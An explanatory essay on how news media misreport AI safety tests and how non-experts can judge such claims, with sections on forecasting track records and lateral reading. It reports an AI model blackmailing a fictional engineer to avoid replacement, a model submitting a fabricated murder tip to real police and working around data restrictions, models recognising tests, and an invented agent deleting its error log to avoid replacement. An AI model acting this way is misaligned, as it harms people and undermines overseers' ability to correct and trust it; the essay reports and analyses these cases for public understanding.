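Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes a test in which Claude played an office assistant at an invented company. Invented e-mails revealed that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and they arranged the scenario so that it could either accept its replacement or use the secret.

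Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, and in one version of the test it made this threat in 84% of runs. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

Later coverage dropped many of these conditions. In 2026, Anthropic announced that newer models no longer resorted to blackmail in its tests. Blockport's *Anthropic* reported in its headline that Claude had "stopped blackmailing engineers after retraining". A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that Claude used to blackmail real engineers, although the engineer in the test and his affair were fictional. The Gulf News headline, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, doesn't mention a test either. Both articles explained that the behaviour came from simulations.

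The reported frequency also changed. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the model had misbehaved "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios" in evaluations before its release. The figure comes from a follow-up study that Anthropic published about a month after the release, and it is the share of runs of a single scenario that ended in blackmail. The newspaper's wording suggests that researchers tried many different situations and the model turned to blackmail in nearly all of them.

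Even the correct percentage is easy to misread. It is the chance of blackmail in a situation that researchers had designed to bring it about, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Similarly, crash tests help engineers learn about cars but can't be used to estimate how often drivers crash.

Readers who learn about the test conditions can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the result as something the researchers told the model to do. The researchers created a situation that tempted the model to blackmail someone, but they didn't instruct it to. The result is decent evidence that a model can choose a harmful action to avoid being replaced, which is the fourth step of the alignment argument.

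Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself. A model can copy a story without feeling hatred, but a headline that contains both "blackmail" and "evil AI" does little to discourage readers from imagining that the model hates people.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude models had exploited a software flaw, got round restrictions on data, and submitted a form they should have left alone. They did this on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

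Most of the headlines were about one case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but not submitting forms. On 18 July, Claude reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip through the page's form that said "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

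The headlines were mostly accurate about what Claude did. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) kept to the police statement. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, and Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, used stronger words, but the model had written as if it were a witness. Their headlines left out the assignment. Without it, readers have to supply a motive, and the obvious ones, such as mischief or a wish to mislead the police, are human. Anthropic said Claude had probably just been producing example content, but added that its view might change.

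A headline can mention the test without becoming dull or long. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) does so in nine words, and Bot Mutiny's full headline also ends with "During a Test".

Some coverage also shifted the blame from Anthropic to its AI. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*, the police called the "rogue behavior" unacceptable. In the statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, they applied the word "unacceptable" to the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". They also objected to an AI system presenting an invention as a witness's account. But the delay was the fault of people at Anthropic, who took 72 days to notice the tip and then another nine or ten to tell the police. Researchers who worry about oversight would find those 72 days at least as interesting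 as the tip.

Readers also can't tell how common such behaviour is, because neither Fortune nor Bot Mutiny reports how many similar runs ended harmlessly. The tip wasn't typical of the behaviours Anthropic disclosed, most of which the company classed as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. Those cases are closer to the alignment researchers' argument, since the system put its task ahead of a limit that people had set. The tip spread furthest because a murder makes a better headline than a restriction on data, but it was less informative about control.

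"It was only a test" would be a poor summary of the 2026 Philadelphia case. A model sent a false statement about a real victim to a real police department, and only a spam filter kept the tip from reaching detectives. In the 2025 blackmail story, a different model had threatened an invented engineer. A reader who learned from that story that "test" means "simulation" would underestimate what happened in Philadelphia.

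### Which cues might cause these mistakes

It is tempting to blame each misconception on a particular cue. The table lists some plausible pairs, with the evidence for each.

| Mistaken belief | Cue that may produce it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI must be conscious to be dangerous | Wording such as "thinks" and "decides" | Hou and colleagues found that a single reading of such wording hardly changed most opinions of AI, but their main measures didn't cover this belief |
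| Dangerous AI must be hostile | Film plots | People borrow from films to describe bad futures, but nobody has shown that films cause this belief |
| AI is only a tool | More news about misuse than about loss of control | Researchers have measured the coverage, but not its effect on this belief |
| A simulated event really happened | Headlines that omit the test | The omissions are easy to document, but their effect on readers is unmeasured |
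| Warnings of extinction are only marketing | The speaker's company ties | Most Americans distrust AI executives, yet most also share the worry |

Only the first cue has been tested directly in an experiment on AI, and the result was mostly negative. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people somewhat more afraid of AI, but they could have been thinking of robots, terrorists or a badly chosen training objective.

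In Bryson Gillette's survey, high scorers got their news mainly from science communicators and traditional outlets, while everyone else got it mainly from social media and traditional outlets. This may be because science communicators teach people more, or because people who already know more seek them out.

The headline effect would be the easiest to test. Researchers could show half the participants a blackmail headline that mentions the simulation and the other half one that doesn't, then ask everyone a week later whether a real engineer received a threat. They should also give some participants the full article, because both Blockport and Gulf News explained in the text what they had left out at the top.

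### Whether the details matter for policy

One reply is that the public has the main point right. Alignment researchers say that AI companies are building something they may not be able to control and that somebody should check it before release. Most Americans agree at least that it should be checked. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 91% said guardrails for AI were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. People can likewise demand safety trials for medicines and leave the pharmacology to regulators.

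Bryson Gillette's results provide some evidence for this view. 71% of high scorers either never wanted expert-level AI built or wanted proof first that it could be made safe and kept under control, compared with 45% of low scorers. If support for caution depended on misconceptions, it should be weakest among people who know the most. Correcting the public's mistakes might therefore leave support for regulation unchanged, or even increase it.

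The reply is weaker when legislators have to choose a particular rule. If the danger is misuse, it makes sense to screen customers, punish criminals and keep powerful models in the hands of reputable companies. These measures would not have prevented the false tip, which came from a reputable company's own test and involved no criminal. Voters who think only of misuse may consider a law complete even if it ignores models used inside the companies.

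The popular stories also make people accept the wrong reassurances. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious will relax on hearing that it isn't, and someone who expects AI to hate people may be reassured by a polite chatbot. But whether a system is conscious or polite has little bearing on whether its goals match its developers' intentions.

Safety standards for AI are popular, and a standard usually requires a product to pass a test. Few people are likely to know that a model can sometimes recognise the test, as Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently did. A pass may then show only that the model behaves well when it is being tested, and a regulator would need less recognisable tests or some way of monitoring models in use. Voters don't have to design these, but they can't judge whether a standard would work if they have never heard of the problem.

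Support based on a misunderstood story may also not last. A person who became worried because Claude "blackmailed engineers" may feel cheated on learning that the engineer was invented, and may then dismiss better evidence too. Anthropic published both the blackmail test and the false tip voluntarily, but a company that expects headlines to omit the test conditions has a motive to publish less. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who found the October disclosure encouraging but thought it underlined the need for independent verification.

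## Track records and other checks a non-expert can make

A reader who can't follow an argument about alignment can still find out whether its author's earlier predictions came true, what other people say about that author, and whether an alarming event happened in a test or in ordinary use. Goldman described five kinds of evidence a novice can use and thought track records might be the best of them. People who made predictions about AI in 2022 now have a track record.

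### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The tournament produced the median estimates of extinction risk from superforecasters and AI experts mentioned earlier. Participants also answered shorter-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

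Four of these questions concerned AI's scores on tests. The table shows how probable each group had thought the result that AI actually achieved.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
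| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In each row, the ratio between the columns favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which explains all four results, so a fairer overall ratio is closer to that of a single row.

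Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 questions, so the results don't show that AI experts are also the better guide to extinction risk. Both groups, for example, overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air in 2024. Climate specialists expected 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that people who expected catastrophe had forecast about as well as people who didn't.

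The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. They did far better than a sample of the educated public, though, and their median forecast was much more accurate than a typical forecaster's. A reader who wants to know about AI two years from now should therefore prefer a group's median forecast to that of one confident person on television.

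Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives some evidence that people can fear AI without exaggerating its progress. It covers 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best AI system scored 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Where their forecasts of AI's abilities were badly wrong, they were mostly too low. Few unworried people took part, however, so the survey can't show whether worried or unworried people forecast better.

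### When experts now expect human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has since questioned a different panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

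A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance in that case that it arrives by 2050, the overall chance is roughly 40%.

The panel may also be underestimating AI, as the forecasters of 2022 did. It predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is a reason to think AGI could come earlier than the panel expects, but it gives little reason to change one's estimate of how AGI would affect people.

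### Why a good record says little about extinction

Someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge how AI will affect the world. Epoch AI's forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue is a far simpler consequence of AI than extinction, and the forecasters had earlier revenue figures to go on.

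Forecasters also build a record by predicting many events. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events and about ten happen, that person's "10%" has a clear meaning. A study of about a million forecasts, described in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that the probabilities on forecasting platforms generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

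Extinction can happen only once, so it is hard to judge forecasts of it by their outcomes. Suppose one researcher gives it a 10% chance within a decade and another gives it 1%. They put the chance of a safe decade at 90% and 99%, so a safe decade would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.1, which barely helps a reader choose between them. Extinction would favour the first by 10 to 1, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

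The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends judging forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, but acknowledges that nobody has shown how to extend the method to much longer periods. Without outcomes to correct them, people's estimates can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between differently worded questions. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

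Readers can still look up what a particular person has predicted. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five predictions by early September and counted four as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate can't be applied to AI forecasts in general. Hinton's miss suggests that understanding neural networks doesn't enable someone to predict what will happen to a profession, but it isn't much evidence about extinction.

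Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. A reader who asks a chatbot for the probability of extinction will get a number, but the chatbot has no more of a track record on that question than anyone else.

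### Finding out who is behind a claim

Professional fact checkers usually leave an unfamiliar web page almost at once and look up what other sources say about its author, a technique called lateral reading. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One site, which argued against higher minimum wages, described its parent organisation as a nonprofit that sponsored nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and its parent organisation.

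All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm, in less than three and a half minutes on average. Only six of the historians and 40% of the students did so, and they took longer, even though the researchers gave a hint to anyone who was stuck. Careful reading could even mislead people. When the historians read an article about bullying published by a small splinter group of paediatricians, seven of them took its list of references as a sign that it was trustworthy.

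Researchers have since taught lateral reading to students. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes lessons added to an online nutrition course. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a trial in American high schools. *College students are bombarded by misinformation* (Digital Inquiry Group) reports on a government course at Georgia State University.

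| Study | Students | Lessons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakstone and colleagues | 87 | Four hours | Average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13 |
| High schools (Andrews) | About 500, half of whom took the lessons | Five hours | Scores doubled, but only to half the available points |
| Georgia State (Digital Inquiry Group) | 3,488 | Two and a half hours | Scores rose by 18% |

The high-school study is the best evidence because it had a comparison group. In the other two, some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice.

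More of the nutrition students learned to search than learned to interpret what they found. Before the lessons, three of the 87 left the page to check a website that disputed climate science. Afterwards 67 did, but 31 of them still judged the site credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

Searching online can also make false stories more believable. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. It could happen, for instance, if the top results repeat the story. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching. The benefit of searching probably depends on what the search engine returns and whether people know which results to trust.

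Lateral reading is harder to apply to AI. The researchers chose websites with concealed sponsors, so finding the sponsor was most of the task. Many of the interests in the AI dispute are already public, and a search for either Hinton or Yann LeCun will turn up prizes, admirers and critics. A student who learned to distrust a site because Exxon had funded it might also dismiss every AI company and every charity whose donors worry about extinction, leaving few sources to consult.

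Searching for other coverage works better for tracing a story than for settling an argument. A search can show that ten articles rest on one company report, or that the organisation in the headline has denied the story. Anyone who looked up Colonel Hamilton's story about a killer drone a few days after his talk became news would have found the Air Force's denial.

### Four questions for a headline

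Once readers have found the original report, four questions will tell them most of what they can learn without training:

- Did somebody observe this, or is somebody predicting it?
- Did it happen in a test or in ordinary use?
- How often did it happen, and out of how many attempts?
- Who else has seen the data?

In an invented news article headlined "AI agent erased its own records to avoid being replaced", a software company tested an AI agent that looks after office files. Researchers told the agent that engineers would replace it if its error log showed too many faults. The agent deleted the log in 24 of 200 runs, and in 2 of another 200 runs in which nobody mentioned replacement. A university team read the records of all 400 runs but did not repeat the test. The article ends with a prediction from the company's head of safety that agents will be doing this in real offices within two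 years.

| Question | Answer | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Observed or predicted? | Researchers observed the deletions. The head of safety predicted the rest. | The test results don't establish the two-year forecast. |
| Test or use? | A test | No customer lost any records. |
| How often? | 12% of runs with the threat, 1% without it | The threat made deletion more likely. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary offices. |
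| Who else has seen the data? | A university team | The company is unlikely to have made up the results, but the test may still have a flaw. |

The headline accurately describes what the agent did, and the gap between 12% and 1% gives some support to the phrase "to avoid being replaced". But a reader who saw only the headline could easily think the agent had destroyed a real company's files. A reader who dismissed it as "only a test" would also be wrong, because the test showed that the agent sometimes interferes with evidence about its own mistakes.

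The same questions apply to good news. Suppose the company announces a month later that its updated agent no longer deletes records, based on 300 test runs with no deletions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result makes a rate above 1% unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 5,000 deletions in a million similar jobs. The agent might also have recognised that it was being tested, and this time nobody outside the company has seen the data.

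The third and fourth questions are often the hardest to answer, because companies may not publish the number of runs or let outsiders see the records. A claim can still be true without those answers, but the reader has to rely on the company's honesty and competence.

Nobody has tested this set of questions on readers, and other brief lessons have had small effects. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people who read a full briefing on the strategies behind misinformation had an 80% chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, compared with 76% without it. They became more sceptical of false claims but not of true ones. However, the average gap between ratings of true and false claims did not differ significantly between the groups. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, found that a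 chatbot improved people's ability to tell true from false by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which means a random chatbot user would outscore a random person from the control group about 53% of the time.

### Advice for reporters

Reporters can ask these questions before publication. The best-known guide for them is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022). It is based on more than 50 stories from five outlets, including the *New York Times* and CNN, and sorts the pitfalls into four groups: misleading comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of sources with a vested interest, and neglect of limitations.

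Several of Kapoor and Narayanan's warnings closely match the four questions. They warn against printing a figure such as "90% accuracy" without explaining how it was measured, treating a company's researchers as neutral, and misreporting studies. Their example of misreporting is a *New York Times* article that said studies showed machine-learning systems could greatly improve students' results, but cited a paper that never mentioned machine learning.

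*Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for teaching journalists, reprints the list. Later guides include the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit*, which covers how to communicate both risks and benefits.

Kapoor and Narayanan documented the mistakes but didn't test whether reporters who use the list make fewer of them. A newsroom could test this by giving the list to a random half of its reporters and having people who don't know who received it count the errors in everyone's articles. The classroom studies are a poor substitute because they give students credit for spotting a dubious source, and a reporter who spots one may still have an hour to file the story and nobody else to call.

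In *From Hype to Reality*, a 2025 study for the Pulitzer Center, Fermiano and Goerg suggest that lack of training is only part of the problem. They interviewed 12 experts and surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries between June and September 2024. They conclude that coverage leans towards optimism and often overlooks harm, and they blame technical complexity, secretive companies, economic pressure and limited access to independent experts. A reporter whose checklist includes calling an independent expert may still be unable to reach one. The surveyed journalists were volunteers, and only half had ever written about AI. Most of the 12 experts worked on subjects such as digital rights, ethics and governance, and few were optimistic about AI, so a different panel might have complained more about alarmism.

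### Guarding against both errors

Most of this advice targets hype, and a reporter who follows it too literally may dismiss a true warning. The first pitfall on Kapoor and Narayanan's list is describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision, "or implying that they may soon be able to do so". Avoiding such descriptions was sensible in September 2022, when the examples included software for marking homework. Four years later, a reporter who avoided them would have missed the story of Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

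Kapoor and Narayanan list unjustified claims about future progress as another pitfall. Their example is a 2021 prediction in the *New York Times* that chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". ChatGPT launched two months after they published the list. They could fairly reply that they objected to the lack of evidence, which is a fault even when the prediction comes true. But a hurried reporter may remember only that forecasts of rapid progress are hype, and the 2022 tournament shows that forecasters can also underestimate progress.

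The list guards against one kind of complacency by having reporters look for bias, poor testing and other limitations, but it has no pitfall for understating what AI can do. In the companion post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments found little sign of that effect on individual readers.

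A fairer list would pair each mistake with its opposite.

| Believing too much | Believing too little |
|---|---|
| Reporting a test as a real event | Dismissing a result because it came from a test |
| Presenting a forecast as a finding | Rejecting a forecast because it hasn't happened yet |
| Quoting a company's warning without mentioning its interests | Quoting a company's reassurance without mentioning its interests |
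| Giving a failure rate without the conditions | Reporting "no failures" without the number of attempts |
| Saying AI will soon do something, without evidence | Saying AI can't do something, based on an old model |

Anyone who tests such a list should count both the false claims people accept and the accurate ones they reject. Suppose an editor receives ten accurate reports about AI and ten false ones, and runs nine of the accurate ones and six of the false ones. After training in how to spot hype, she runs six accurate reports and three false ones. The share of her published stories that are accurate has risen from 60% to 67%, but only because she has become more suspicious of everything. She rejects three more reports of each kind, so readers lose three true stories. If training had improved her judgement, she would have dropped the false reports and kept the accurate ones.
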